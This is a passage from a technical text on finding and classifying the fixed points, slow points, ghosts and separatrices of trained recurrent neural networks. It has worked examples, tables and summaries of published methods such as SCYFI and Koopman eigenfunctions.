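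The optimiser's settings also limit how far a search can move. rnntoolkit uses Adam, which changes each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at most in each iteration. With the default learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at most 5,000 iterations, a search can change each unit's activation by only about 0.5. It may therefore stop before it reaches a fixed point, and the routine still returns the candidate along with its q value. Users need to check q before counting a candidate as a fixed point.

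A tolerance on q is easier to judge when converted to a speed, √(2q). The table does this for some published values, taking one unit of time as one second, and compares the distances covered in 30 seconds. That is the longest gap between inputs in one of Sussillo and Barak's tasks, in which a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received.

| q | Speed | Distance in 30 time units | Use |
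|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | 0.42 | Loosest limit for slow points, Sussillo and Barak |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0004 | Slow points for a linear copy of the network, Sussillo and Barak |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00004 | Default in rnntoolkit |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Fixed points of the memory network and sine generator, Sussillo and Barak |

A strict tolerance is better for finding isolated fixed points, because a search with a loose one can report resting states that do not exist. For example, the one-unit switch with an input of −0.6 has only its low state, but q has a local minimum of about 0.002 near x = 0.881. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search would count it as a second resting state.

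A strict tolerance is wrong for a network that stores a graded value, because it excludes the slow points that store it. In the averaging task, Sussillo and Barak varied the tolerance between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁴ and made 200 search attempts at each level. They chose 10⁻¹⁰ for their linear approximation of the network, as a compromise between accuracy at each point and coverage of the surface of slow points.

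These searches stopped as soon as q fell below the limit, so each one ended at a different place depending on where it started. The number of distinct slow points therefore keeps growing with the number of starts, while the number of isolated fixed points levels off, which helps to tell the two cases apart.

Rounding error also limits how strict a tolerance can be. In double precision, each unit's velocity has an error of around 10⁻¹⁶, which gives a q of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ for 1,000 units. The tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ is therefore about as strict as double precision allows. In single precision, the default in rnntoolkit, the corresponding q is about 2 × 10⁻¹², slightly above the package's own tolerance.

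Tolerances from different papers are hard to compare directly because q depends on network size and time step. q is a sum over units, so the same value allows less movement per unit in a larger network. If a discrete network advances a tenth of a time constant per step, its change per step is a tenth of its velocity, so its q is 100 times smaller than that of the continuous version at the same state.

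### Merging duplicates and discarding strays

Six hundred searches may end at a few dozen distinct points, each reached many times with small rounding differences. Sussillo and Barak report the number of distinct points but give no rule for merging duplicates. rnntoolkit treats points as the same if they agree to within 0.001.

The merging distance must be larger than the position error left by the stopping tolerance. A search that stops at speed √(2q) is still about √(2q)/|λ| from the fixed point, where λ is the slope or eigenvalue along the direction of the error. For the unstable point of the one-unit switch, λ is 0.807, so stopping at q = 10⁻⁵ leaves an error of about 0.006. A merging distance of 0.001 would then split one fixed point into several, which appear as a tight cluster with nearly the same eigenvalues.

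The last step removes points far from any state that the network visits, since they are unlikely to affect its behaviour. Sussillo and Barak do not describe this step, which comes from later software. rnntoolkit compares each point with the starting states. The packages renn and BrainPy compare the points with one another and drop any that has no close neighbour. BrainPy's default distance limit is 1.0, while renn keeps every point unless the user sets a limit.

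The neighbour rule works for line attractors, where the points lie close together, but it can delete the fixed points that are evidence for a switch. At an input of −0.3, the three fixed points of the one-unit switch are 2.58 and 1.20 apart, so a limit of 1.0 would delete all three. For a test of bistability, it is safer to compare points with the states the network visits, or to keep every point and report its distance.

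Even distance from the visited states can be a misleading way to filter fixed points. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a chaotic network, one whose activity never settles. They found that the fixed points and the activity occupy separate shells of state space, so a strict distance filter could remove every fixed point in such a network.

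### The 3-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore has to remember three independent bits, which have eight combinations.

The network had 1,000 tanh units with random connections. Training changed only the output weights, but because the outputs fed back into the network, this also changed its dynamics. After training, Sussillo and Barak ran the network through all 24 transitions that flip a single bit, took 600 states from those runs and minimised q starting from each, with the input at zero.

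The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions each. Sussillo and Barak plotted the eight memories along the three directions in which the activity varied most. The memories lay roughly at the corners of a cube, with the single-bit transitions along its edges. A network started just to either side of a saddle with one unstable direction moved to one of two memories.

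A cube has only 12 edges, so if each of the 16 saddles sits on an edge, some edges have more than one. Sussillo and Barak found pairs of memories with more than one saddle between them, and they contrast this with networks designed by hand to store eight patterns, which have no such redundant saddles. They found no obvious use for the two points with four unstable directions.

To test whether the network uses the saddles, they took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased the size of the pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. After a weak pulse, the state returned to the old memory. As the pulse grew, the state's path came closer to the saddle, and beyond a certain size the state crossed over and settled in the new memory. The one-unit switch behaves the same way when a pulse is barely too short or barely long enough. The experiment tested one of the 24 transitions directly.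 For the others, the evidence is the position of the saddles and the paths leading away from them.

### Fixed points that the search missed

The 26 points cannot be all of the network's fixed points. Its equations contain no constant bias and tanh(0) = 0, so with zero input the state in which every activation is zero is a fixed point. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), all other fixed points come in pairs with opposite signs. The total is therefore odd, if it is finite, and 26 is even.

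The Poincaré–Hopf theorem, a result from topology, gives a stronger check. Far from the origin, the leak −x outweighs the bounded tanh terms, so every state there moves inwards. The theorem then implies that, if no fixed point is at a bifurcation, those with an even number of unstable directions (including attractors, which have none) outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The one-unit switch satisfies this rule, with two stable fixed points and one unstable one.

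The flip-flop network has 10 known points with an even number and 16 with an odd number, so the search missed at least seven. One of them is probably the all-zero state, which lies in the middle of the cube, away from the transitions that supplied the starting states.

In the sine-wave generator, the search found one fixed point with two unstable directions for 47 of the 51 inputs, which fits the same rule. For the four slowest oscillations, Sussillo and Barak report exactly two fixed points, the second lying outside the oscillation. By the rule, there must be at least one more, unless one of the two is at a bifurcation.

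This does not undermine their account of how the networks work, which depends on fixed points near the activity and on the pulse test. But the seven missing points could include more attractors, so the search does not show that the flip-flop network has only eight. Likewise, finding one attractor does not show that a network has no second one. The counting rule can show that a list of fixed points is incomplete, but a list that satisfies the rule may still be missing points that cancel out in the count, such as one attractor and one saddle.

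### Following a curve from one point to the next

In 2018, Golub and Sussillo turned the 2013 method into a toolbox called FixedPointFinder, and rnntoolkit contains a search class of the same name. Other methods avoid running many separate searches.

In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) try to solve the fixed-point equations globally instead of searching near particular states. They use a directional fiber, which is the set of all states where the velocity is parallel to one chosen direction, counting zero velocity as parallel to every direction. The fiber is in general a curve that passes through every fixed point, so a computer can follow it and record each state where the velocity is zero.

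In the two-variable example, if the chosen direction is that of the x₁ axis, the velocity is parallel to it wherever dx₂/dt = 0, which is the straight line x₂ = x₁/2. Along this line dx₁/dt is (1 − x₁²)x₁/2, which is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. Following the line from one end to the other therefore finds both attractors and the saddle, without needing starting points that happen to lie near them. In larger networks the curve can consist of separate pieces, and following only one piece will miss any fixed points on the others.

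### Training a second network to supply the points

The standard search finds fixed points but does not identify which one governs a given state. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train a second, smaller network alongside the recurrent one that takes a state and returns a nearby fixed or slow point. Together, the two networks also produce a simplified copy of the recurrent network, linearized at each step around the point the second network supplies.

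The training error has four parts. Two measure how well the recurrent network and its copy perform the task. The third measures the squared distance each supplied point moves in one step, which is twice its q. The fourth measures the distance between the states of the network and its copy. On a version of the flip-flop task with a 100-unit gated recurrent network, the supplied points matched those found afterwards by a standard search. The solution had eight fixed points, one for each memory, and was the same across different random starting weights.

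The last two parts of the error also shape the recurrent network, pushing it towards a solution that linear approximations describe well. Smith and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for building an interpretable network. It is a drawback for finding out what ordinary training produces, because it changes the network being studied. The method also cannot analyse a finished network without training it further.

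### Exact solutions for rectified linear units

The fixed-point equations can be solved exactly for networks of rectified linear units, which output their activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are positive, the network is linear, and we can find its fixed point with linear algebra. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents SCYFI, an algorithm that uses this to find fixed points and cycles, which are sequences of states that repeat after a fixed number of steps.

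Two units that inhibit each other show how it works:

next x = 0.5x − max(y, 0) + 1

next y = 0.5y − max(x, 0) + 1

Each of the two units can be positive or not, so there are four regions. For each region, we assume its signs, solve the resulting linear equations and check whether the solution has those signs.

| Assumed signs of x and y | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x positive, y negative | (2, −2) | Attractor |
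| x negative, y positive | (−2, 2) | Attractor |
| Both positive | (2/3, 2/3) | Saddle |
| Both negative | (2, 2) | Signs contradict the assumption, so not a fixed point |

The network is bistable. The table covers every region, so it proves that the network has exactly three fixed points, which no number of q minimisations could prove.

With M units there are 2ᴹ regions, and SCYFI avoids checking them all by using each failed guess to choose the next region. If it starts in the region where both units are negative, it gets the solution (2, 2), which lies in the region where both are positive. It tries that region next and finds the saddle. Eisenmann and colleagues report that this reaches a fixed point or cycle far sooner than an exhaustive search would. They also applied the method to a network they had trained to reproduce the recorded voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron. That network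 has 2²⁰ regions, about a million, and SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. A search that minimises q for one step of the network would miss such a cycle, because the state keeps changing.

Every point that SCYFI finds is exact, but the guarantee that it finds all of them is weaker. The proof of completeness relies on drawing enough random starting regions that all 2ᴹ have almost certainly come up. For ten units and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula that Eisenmann and colleagues give requires 4,714 draws. That makes any one particular region 99 per cent likely to come up, but ten units have 1,024 regions, so about ten would still be missing on average. Making it 99 per cent likely that all of them come up takes up to about 11,800 draws, while checking each region once takes 1,024 checks and misses none.

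For small networks, exhaustive checking is the better way to prove that the list of fixed points is complete. A 20-unit network requires solving about a million small linear problems, which an ordinary computer can do. A 64-unit network would require solving 1.8 × 10¹⁹. SCYFI can search a network of that size quickly, but it may miss some fixed points.

The evidence for its speed is also only experimental for networks with several fixed points, which are the ones that matter for bistability. Eisenmann and colleagues prove fast convergence for two kinds of network, but both have weights so small that every step brings any two states closer together, so they have only one fixed point.

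The algorithm also has trouble with exact line attractors, because the linear equations then have infinitely many solutions, and it isn't designed to find slow points. It does not apply to tanh or gated networks, which are not linear in any region. For such networks, numerical searches can show that two attractors and a saddle exist, but finding only one attractor does not rule out another.

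## Telling a bistable switch from a line attractor

A search that minimises q returns a list of states where the network rests or nearly rests, but the list alone does not show whether the network is a switch or an integrator. The difference may not appear within a trial, because a state that drifts slowly enough looks like one that has settled. Distinguishing them requires the Jacobian at each point, the speed between points, and simulations much longer than the task.

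### Reading stability from the Jacobian

Linearisation replaces the network's rule near a point with the best straight-line approximation to it. In continuous time, a small displacement δ from a fixed point changes approximately as

dδ/dt = Jδ

For a tanh network, the entry of J in row i and column j is W_ij sech²(x_j), minus 1 on the diagonal. When a unit's output is close to 1 or −1, sech²(x_j) is close to zero, so small changes in x_j barely affect the other units. The same weights therefore give a different Jacobian at each point.

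A displacement along an eigenvector of J scales as e^(λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If J has a pair of complex eigenvalues, the state also rotates around the fixed point.

In discrete time, J contains the derivatives of F, each step multiplies the displacement by λ, and the stability boundary is |λ| = 1. The time constant is −1/Re(λ) in continuous time and −1/ln|λ| steps in discrete time.

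| Eigenvalue per step | Time constant in steps | Displacement left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% |
| 1.01 | none (grows) | 270% |

On the usual plot of eigenvalues, 0.99 and 0.999 nearly overlap, although a memory with an eigenvalue of 0.999 lasts ten times as long. The durations also have to be converted from steps into time. If each step covers a tenth of a unit's time constant, an eigenvalue of 0.99 corresponds to a memory of about 100 steps, or only 10 time constants.

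### The two-dimensional example by hand

The example that Sussillo and Barak use to show how the search finds saddles is small enough to classify by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Its fixed points are (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). The rows of its Jacobian are (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (1/2, −1).

At the origin the rows are (0, 1) and (1/2, −1). The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix solve λ² − (trace)λ + determinant = 0, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here the trace is −1 and the determinant is −1/2:

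λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, so λ = (−1 ± √3)/2

The eigenvalues are about 0.366 and −1.366, so the origin is a saddle. Displacements along its unstable direction, (1, 0.366), grow by a factor of e every 2.7 time units. Displacements along its stable direction, (1, −1.366), shrink by the same factor every 0.73 time units.

At (1, 1/2) the rows of the Jacobian are (−1, 0) and (1/2, −1), and both eigenvalues are −1. The Jacobian at (−1, −1/2) is identical. Both points are therefore attractors, and a small disturbance at either decays within a few time units. No eigenvalue is near zero, so this system is clearly a switch.

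### When to trust the linear picture

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this method. As Smith and colleagues explain, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation in some region around a hyperbolic fixed point. A fixed point is hyperbolic if none of its eigenvalues lies on the boundary of stability, which is a real part of zero in continuous time or a magnitude of 1 in discrete time.

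The linear approximation can fail on the boundary, as it does for the one-unit network with a self-connection of exactly 1. With no input, the network's equation is dx/dt = −x + tanh(x). Near zero the velocity is about −x³/3, and a unit that starts at 0.5 falls to about 0.12 after 100 time constants. The slope at the origin is zero, so the linear approximation predicts that the unit stays at 0.5. It would make the same prediction if the cubic term had the opposite sign, although the unit would then move away from zero.

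Every point on an exact line attractor has a zero eigenvalue along the line, so the theorem does not cover the case in which a stored value might drift. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. That is reasonable for explaining what a network does within a trial, but less reassuring for counting its attractors.

The theorem also does not specify how large the region is. For the approximation to be useful, Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than the velocity at the point itself, which is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point. The linear term must also be larger than the quadratic term, the next in the expansion. For their sine-wave generator, they found that the linear term was at least twice the quadratic term on all 51 oscillations, which helps to explain why fixed points far from the activity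 predicted its frequency so well.

Even these conditions do not show where a basin ends. At the high state of the one-unit switch with an input of −0.3, the linear term exceeds the quadratic one for displacements of up to about 2, but the threshold is only 1.2 below that state, and a unit pushed past it never returns. The Jacobian at an attractor shows how quickly small disturbances die away, but not how large a disturbance can be before the network fails to return.

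Errors also built up over many steps when Smith and colleagues simulated a network using only its linearisations. For ordinarily trained networks, they had to restart the approximation from the network's true state at every step.

### Ghosts

A ghost forms where two fixed points have merged and disappeared, leaving a slow region behind. Sussillo and Barak illustrate it with a system that has one adjustable number, a:

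dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The right-hand side of the second equation is zero when x₂ = x₁. Substituting this into the first gives (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a, so there are two fixed points when a is negative and none when a is positive. The rows of the Jacobian are (−2x₁, 1) and (1, −1).

With a = −0.3, there are two fixed points. The one at x₁ = 1.048 is an attractor, with eigenvalues −0.41 and −2.69, and the one at x₁ = −0.048 is a saddle, with eigenvalues 0.69 and −1.59. As a rises to zero, the two points meet at (1/2, 1/2) and disappear.

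With a = 0.3, the system has no fixed points, but q still has a minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where the velocity is (−0.15, −0.15) and q is therefore 0.0225. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2. Nearby states quickly approach a common path, with a time constant of 0.5 time units, and then drift slowly along it.

The gradient of q is Jᵀv, where v is the velocity, and it must be zero at a minimum. A ghost is a minimum where v is not zero, so J must have a zero eigenvalue there. A ghost can therefore have the same eigenvalues as a point on a line attractor, and only the value of q distinguishes the two.

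A ghost close to the bifurcation can hold a state for a long time. In this system the lowest value of q is a²/4, and for small a the state takes about 2π/√a time units to pass the ghost. That is about 63 units for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. For a = 0.0001, the lowest q is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and a state at the ghost moves by only 0.0015 in each coordinate over a trial of 30 units, so an experimenter who looked only at the trial would mistake it for a stable memory.

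At an input of −0.6, the one-unit switch has a shorter-lived ghost. A unit that starts at 1.104, its high state for an input of −0.5, takes about 6 time constants to fall below 0.6. A test for ignition that lasted 5 time constants would therefore show persistent activity even though the unit has only one attractor.

A quick check is to push the state in the direction of the drift. A state at a ghost then speeds up and does not come back.

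### One weight between a line and a switch

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, start from a pair of units that inhibit each other. With w for the strength of the inhibition, their equations are

dx/dt = −x + max(0, 1 − wy)

dy/dt = −y + max(0, 1 − wx)

When w is 1, every state in which x and y are at least zero and add up to 1 is a fixed point. These states form a line attractor of limited length, with eigenvalues of 0 along the line and −2 across it. While both units are active, the difference between them changes at the rate (w − 1)(x − y), so it grows when w is above 1 and shrinks when w is below 1. The table shows what happens to a pair that starts with a difference of 0.25.

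| Inhibition w | Eigenvalues at the middle point | Resting states | Difference after 10 time constants | Difference after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01, −1.99 | One attractor | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0, −2 | A whole line | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.01 | 0.01, −2.01 | Two attractors, one saddle | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, −3 | Two attractors, one saddle | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three pairs are hard to tell apart after 10 time constants but clearly different after 1,000. The pairs with w = 1.01 and w = 2 have the same kinds of fixed point and both count as bistable, but in a short trial the w = 1.01 pair stores a graded value and the w = 2 pair makes an all-or-none choice.

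Ignition takes place within a fraction of a second, so finding two attractors and a saddle is not enough evidence for it. The saddle's unstable direction might take far longer than a trial to separate the two outcomes. Any report of such a result should include the time constant of that direction, which is 100 for w = 1.01 and 1 for w = 2.

Ságodi and colleagues calculated that a small random change to all four weights, including the units' self-connections, turns the exact line into a single attractor with probability 3/4 and into two attractors with a saddle between them with probability 1/4. The probability that the line itself survives is zero. The state with x on and y off survives only if the changed inhibition is still strong enough to keep y off, which is true for half of all random changes. The same holds for the opposite state, and both survive in a quarter of cases.

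### Three tests

The tests below separate a switch, a row of many attractors and an approximate line attractor. No single one of them is enough.

| Test | Two attractors | Row of many attractors | Approximate line attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | Well below zero at both attractors, one clearly positive at the saddle | Alternately negative and positive along the row | One close to zero all along the line, the rest far below it |
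| q between the resting points | High except at the saddle | Low peaks between many zeros | Very low everywhere |
| Runs far beyond task length | Every start ends in one of two states | Each start ends at a nearby attractor | Starts drift slowly, often to only a few states |

The same row of fixed points can act as a set of discrete attractors or as an approximate line attractor, depending on the time scale. If the state reaches the nearest attractor within a trial, the network rounds the stored value to one of a few levels, but if that takes much longer than a trial, the network keeps the graded value.

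Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, rely mainly on eigenvalues. They trained recurrent networks to answer many yes-or-no questions at once about two hidden quantities, from 20 steps of noisy evidence. In a network trained on 24 questions, the fixed points covered a two-dimensional sheet. Each had two eigenvalues near zero, and the others were much more negative. They conclude that the network stores its estimate of both quantities in a continuous attractor (a line, ring or sheet of resting states).

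The eigenvalues are good evidence that the network can hold graded values for the length of a trial. The stored values also survived when the researchers added a delay before the decision. But eigenvalues near zero cannot show that every point on the sheet is a fixed point, because the pairs with w = 0.99 and w = 1.01 also have eigenvalues near zero. The sheet could instead contain a few isolated attractors with slow drift between them.

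Measuring q between the points helps to fill this gap. The search has to hold the position along the line fixed and minimise q only in the other directions, since otherwise it converges to the nearest resting point. For the inhibitory pair with a difference of 0.25, q is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the slow set at w = 1.01 and about 10,000 times larger, 0.016, for the switch at w = 2.

Smith and colleagues' flip-flop experiment shows why it matters what lies between the fixed points. Their standard gated network stored the eight memories in stable fixed points with saddles between them. In a second network, trained together with its linear copy, each memory's fixed point typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When they loosened the search tolerance, they found more of these marginally stable points between the eight, where the standard network had saddles.

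An eigenvalue of 0.975 gives a time constant of about 40 steps, but the trials lasted only 25. Each input line also sent a new pulse on two thirds of the steps, so the network rarely had to store a bit for more than a few steps. Training therefore put little pressure on it to form true attractors.

### The two-point moving average

Long simulations were decisive for Sussillo and Barak's third trained network, which has 100 units and outputs the average of the last two pulses. Doing this exactly requires storing two graded values, which calls for a plane of fixed points. The trained network instead had a plane of slow points, all with q below 10⁻⁴. Each point had two eigenvalues close to zero, and activity decayed quickly along the other 98 directions.

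The search also found two true fixed points on this surface. One was stable along the surface, and the other was a saddle, with one stable and one unstable direction along the surface. To see how they affected the dynamics elsewhere on the surface, Sussillo and Barak started the network from many slow points with q below 10⁻⁷ and ran it for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial. The states moved slowly along the surface in a pattern organised by the two fixed points.

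At a q of 10⁻⁷ the speed is about 0.00045, so a state that kept this speed would move 0.013 in a trial and 0.45 in 1,000 seconds. The network approximates a plane attractor during the task, but its dynamics are much simpler afterwards. The two fixed points are probably not the only ones. If the network has tanh units, like the other two networks, the counting rule for fixed points requires at least one more.

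To test whether the slow points explained the computation, the researchers replaced the network with a sequence of linear systems, each built around the slow point closest to the current state. After a new pulse, the network has to store that pulse as the latest value and move the previous one into second place. The linear version stored the new pulse much more accurately (mean squared error 0.0067) than it moved the old one (0.074).

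They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights. The output began to drift, q rose at all the slow points, and a fixed point appeared away from the surface. But the surface stayed roughly in place, and the average error remained below 0.01.

### Why the slow surface survives

Ságodi and colleagues explain this resilience with a theorem by Neil Fenichel. An exact continuous attractor needs an eigenvalue of zero at every point, and almost any change to the weights moves some of these eigenvalues away from zero. The eigenvalues for directions across the attractor change by similar amounts, but an eigenvalue of −2 stays strongly negative after a small change, so states off the line still return to it quickly.

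The theorem applies if the set of resting states is bounded and attraction towards it is everywhere clearly faster than motion along it. After a small enough change to the equations, a set of the same shape remains close to the original and still attracts nearby states. States on this new set can leave it only at its ends, and they drift along it at a speed that shrinks in proportion to the size of the change.

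This limits how fast a stored value can degrade. The error after time t, averaged over all starting points on the slow set, is at most t times the highest speed on the set. For the inhibitory pair with w = 1.01, the difference between the units changes by at most 0.01 per time constant, so the error after 10 time constants is at most 0.1.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the highest speed on such a slow set is η, some change to the equations no larger than η turns the set into an exact continuous attractor. The highest speed therefore measures how far a network is from having one.

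They tested the prediction on several models of head direction, an angle that a ring of resting states can store. One was a six-neuron model based on the fruit fly. Random changes to its weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1, left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points on the ring, half attractors and half saddles. The number depended on which weights changed and in what proportion, but stayed the same as the changes grew or shrank within a range.

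The theorem does not specify how small "small enough" is. Another of their models forms an exact ring only with infinitely many neurons. In very small networks, the ring broke down, leaving only a slow plane.

### Trained networks during and after the task

To see whether training finds such solutions, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to keep track of an angle. In one task, the network received the turning speed and had to report its current direction. In the other, it had to remember a position on a circle during a delay. They used three kinds of simple recurrent network and two gated designs, with ten networks for each size.

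They then ran each network without input, collected the slow parts of its paths and fitted a closed curve through them. Fixed points lay where the drift along the curve changed direction. A fixed point was stable if the drift on both sides pointed towards it and a saddle if it pointed away. The most common solution was a ring on which stable points and saddles alternated. In a few networks, the state instead kept circling slowly on small loops arranged around the ring. In the two networks whose eigenvalues they plotted, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero along the ring, and a gap separated it from the second.

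For the turning task, the error at the trained length of 256 steps stayed within the limit set by the highest speed on the ring. In the long run, the error depended on the number of fixed points. If a ring has n evenly spaced attractors with saddles halfway between them, each angle ends up at the nearest attractor, and the average error is 90/n degrees, or 45 degrees for two attractors and 7.5 for twelve. The measured errors were roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Networks that performed equally well at 256 steps could therefore have very different errors after thousands of steps.

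The experiment has two limits. The researchers added noise to the networks' states during training, which favours solutions that pull disturbed states back, so networks trained without noise may behave differently. They also described the shape of the slow set in detail only for a representative sample, and they report only that most solutions had a slow ring.

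## Locating the threshold between two stable states

Eigenvalues and long simulations can show that a network has two attractors with a saddle between them, but not which inputs carry it from one attractor to the other. To see this, keep the one-unit switch at a background input of −0.3 and add a unit y that follows x at double strength:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) − 0.3

dy/dt = −y + 2x

The low state is now (−2.257, −4.514), the saddle is (0.321, 0.642) and the high state is (1.516, 3.032). Because y has no effect on x, the separatrix is the vertical line x = 0.321. A push of 2.58 along x from the low state reaches this line. A push aimed straight at the high state has to be 5.76 long to reach it, since most of the push goes into y. A push along y alone never switches the network.

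Adding the term 0.5(y − 2x) to the first equation leaves the two attractors and the saddle unchanged, because y equals 2x at every fixed point and the term is zero there. But a push of 20 along y now switches the network on. The original and modified networks have the same fixed points but respond differently to the same push because their separatrices differ. The list of fixed points includes only one point on the separatrix, the saddle.

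### Halving the interval

The simplest way to find another point is to run the network from states between the two attractors. The first run starts at their midpoint, with the input held at its background value, and continues until the network settles into one attractor. The midpoint then replaces that attractor as one end of the interval, and the procedure repeats from the new midpoint. For the one-unit switch, the first four midpoints are −0.371 (low), 0.573 (high), 0.101 (low) and 0.337 (high), so the threshold lies between 0.101 and 0.337. Twenty halvings narrow the interval from 3.77 to less than 0.000004.

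The runs get longer as the interval shrinks, because a state close to the threshold leaves it slowly. In the switch, the distance from the threshold grows at a rate of 0.807 per time constant, so each halving adds about 0.86 time constants to the run. For a saddle with a time constant of 100, like that of the slow inhibitory pair in the previous section, each halving adds about 69.

A state very close to the separatrix usually travels along it towards a saddle before turning away to one side. The slowest state on such a run is a good starting point for minimising q, so in larger networks halving can find saddles that a search from ordinary activity misses.

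Each search finds one point on the separatrix, which is a 63-dimensional surface in a network of 64 units. Mapping the whole surface by simulation would require a grid of starting states, and even ten values per unit would give 10⁶⁴ of them. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) therefore maps only flat slices through the state space. The boundaries in these slices had complicated shapes that changed gradually from one slice to the next. The saddles lay on the boundaries within numerical error, as expected if the separatrix consists of the states that end up at a saddle.

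If the network has a third attractor, C, the line between attractors A and B may pass through C's basin, so the bisection has to test whether each run ends at A or somewhere else. It then finds an edge of A's basin, but the basin on the other side may be C's instead of B's. The line may also cross the same boundary several times, and the bisection finds only one of the crossings.

### A function that is zero on the separatrix

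The speed function q turned the search for fixed points into a search for the minima of one number. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, look for a similar number that is zero on the whole separatrix. They call it ψ and require it to grow exponentially as the network runs:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt), with λ > 0

A state on the separatrix moves to the saddle and stays there. If ψ were not zero, it would have to keep growing while the state stood still, so it must be zero everywhere on the separatrix. On either side, ψ grows without limit as the state settles into an attractor, where ψ is infinite. This makes ψ a Koopman eigenfunction.

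Their simplest example is a one-variable system with attractors at ±1 and a threshold at 0:

dx/dt = x − x³

With λ = 1, the function is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|, which is 0.10 at x = 0.1 and 2.06 at x = 0.9. Since ψ grows by a factor of e per unit of time, moving from 0.1 to 0.9 takes ln(20.5), or about 3 time units. The closer a state starts to the threshold, the smaller ψ is and the longer the state takes to reach 0.9.

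For a trained network nobody can write ψ down, so Dabholkar and Barak train another neural network to compute it. Exponential growth along every path is equivalent to a condition on single states:

∇ψ(x) · v(x) = λψ(x)

Here ∇ψ is the gradient of ψ and v is the velocity of the recurrent network. Training draws random states, compares the two sides of the equation, and adjusts ψ to reduce the average squared difference. This step requires only the network's velocity at each state, so the network doesn't have to be simulated.

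A function that is zero everywhere would satisfy the condition. To rule it out, Dabholkar and Barak divide the error by a second error, in which the right-hand side is evaluated at a different random state from the left. Shrinking ψ reduces both errors by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The ratio is 0 for an exact solution and 1 for a constant function.

Some useless functions still satisfy the condition, because multiplying ψ by any function that is constant within each basin gives another solution. If that function is 1 in one basin and 0 in the other, the product is zero across an entire basin and no longer marks the boundary. An extra penalty, the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance, discourages such solutions. The penalty is 0 for a function that is −1 on half of the sampled states and 1 on the other half, but 1 for a function that is 0 on half and 1 on the other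 half. Training therefore favours functions that change sign between the basins.

With several variables, a solution can also be zero on only part of the separatrix. For example, two independent switches, x and y, that each follow the equation above have four attractors, separated by the lines x = 0 and y = 0. A function that depends only on x satisfies the condition but is zero only on the first line. Dabholkar and Barak use interval halving to find points on the separatrix between pairs of attractors, then train several functions on random states scattered around those points. They combine the functions by taking a geometric mean, which is zero wherever any one of them is. As a result, if one function has wrongly collapsed to zero across a basin, the mean is zero there too.

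The samples around each point have to be drawn at several scales. In 64 dimensions, almost all samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lie about 8σ from its centre, so a single scale would train ψ only on a thin shell around each point. The value of λ also needs tuning because it affects how well training converges, though it does not change where ψ is zero. Dabholkar and Barak set λ to 1 for their smallest networks and 0.1 for the largest.

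### Tests on trained networks

Dabholkar and Barak tried the method on three networks that had learned flip-flop tasks. The smallest was a gated network of 2 units that stored one bit, with two attractors and a saddle. Its whole state space can be plotted in a plane, where the zero line of ψ followed the separatrix.

A gated network of three units stored two bits in four attractors. Two learned functions captured the boundary in both directions, one for each direction.

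The largest network had 64 units and stored one bit. Dabholkar and Barak describe it as a plain recurrent network in one place and as a gated one in another. Its separatrix is a 63-dimensional surface that cannot be inspected by eye, so they drew randomly bent curves from one attractor to the other through all 64 dimensions. Each curve has to cross the separatrix. They located the crossing by running the network from 100 points on each curve, and it closely matched the point where ψ was zero. Training ψ took five minutes on a machine with four graphics processors.

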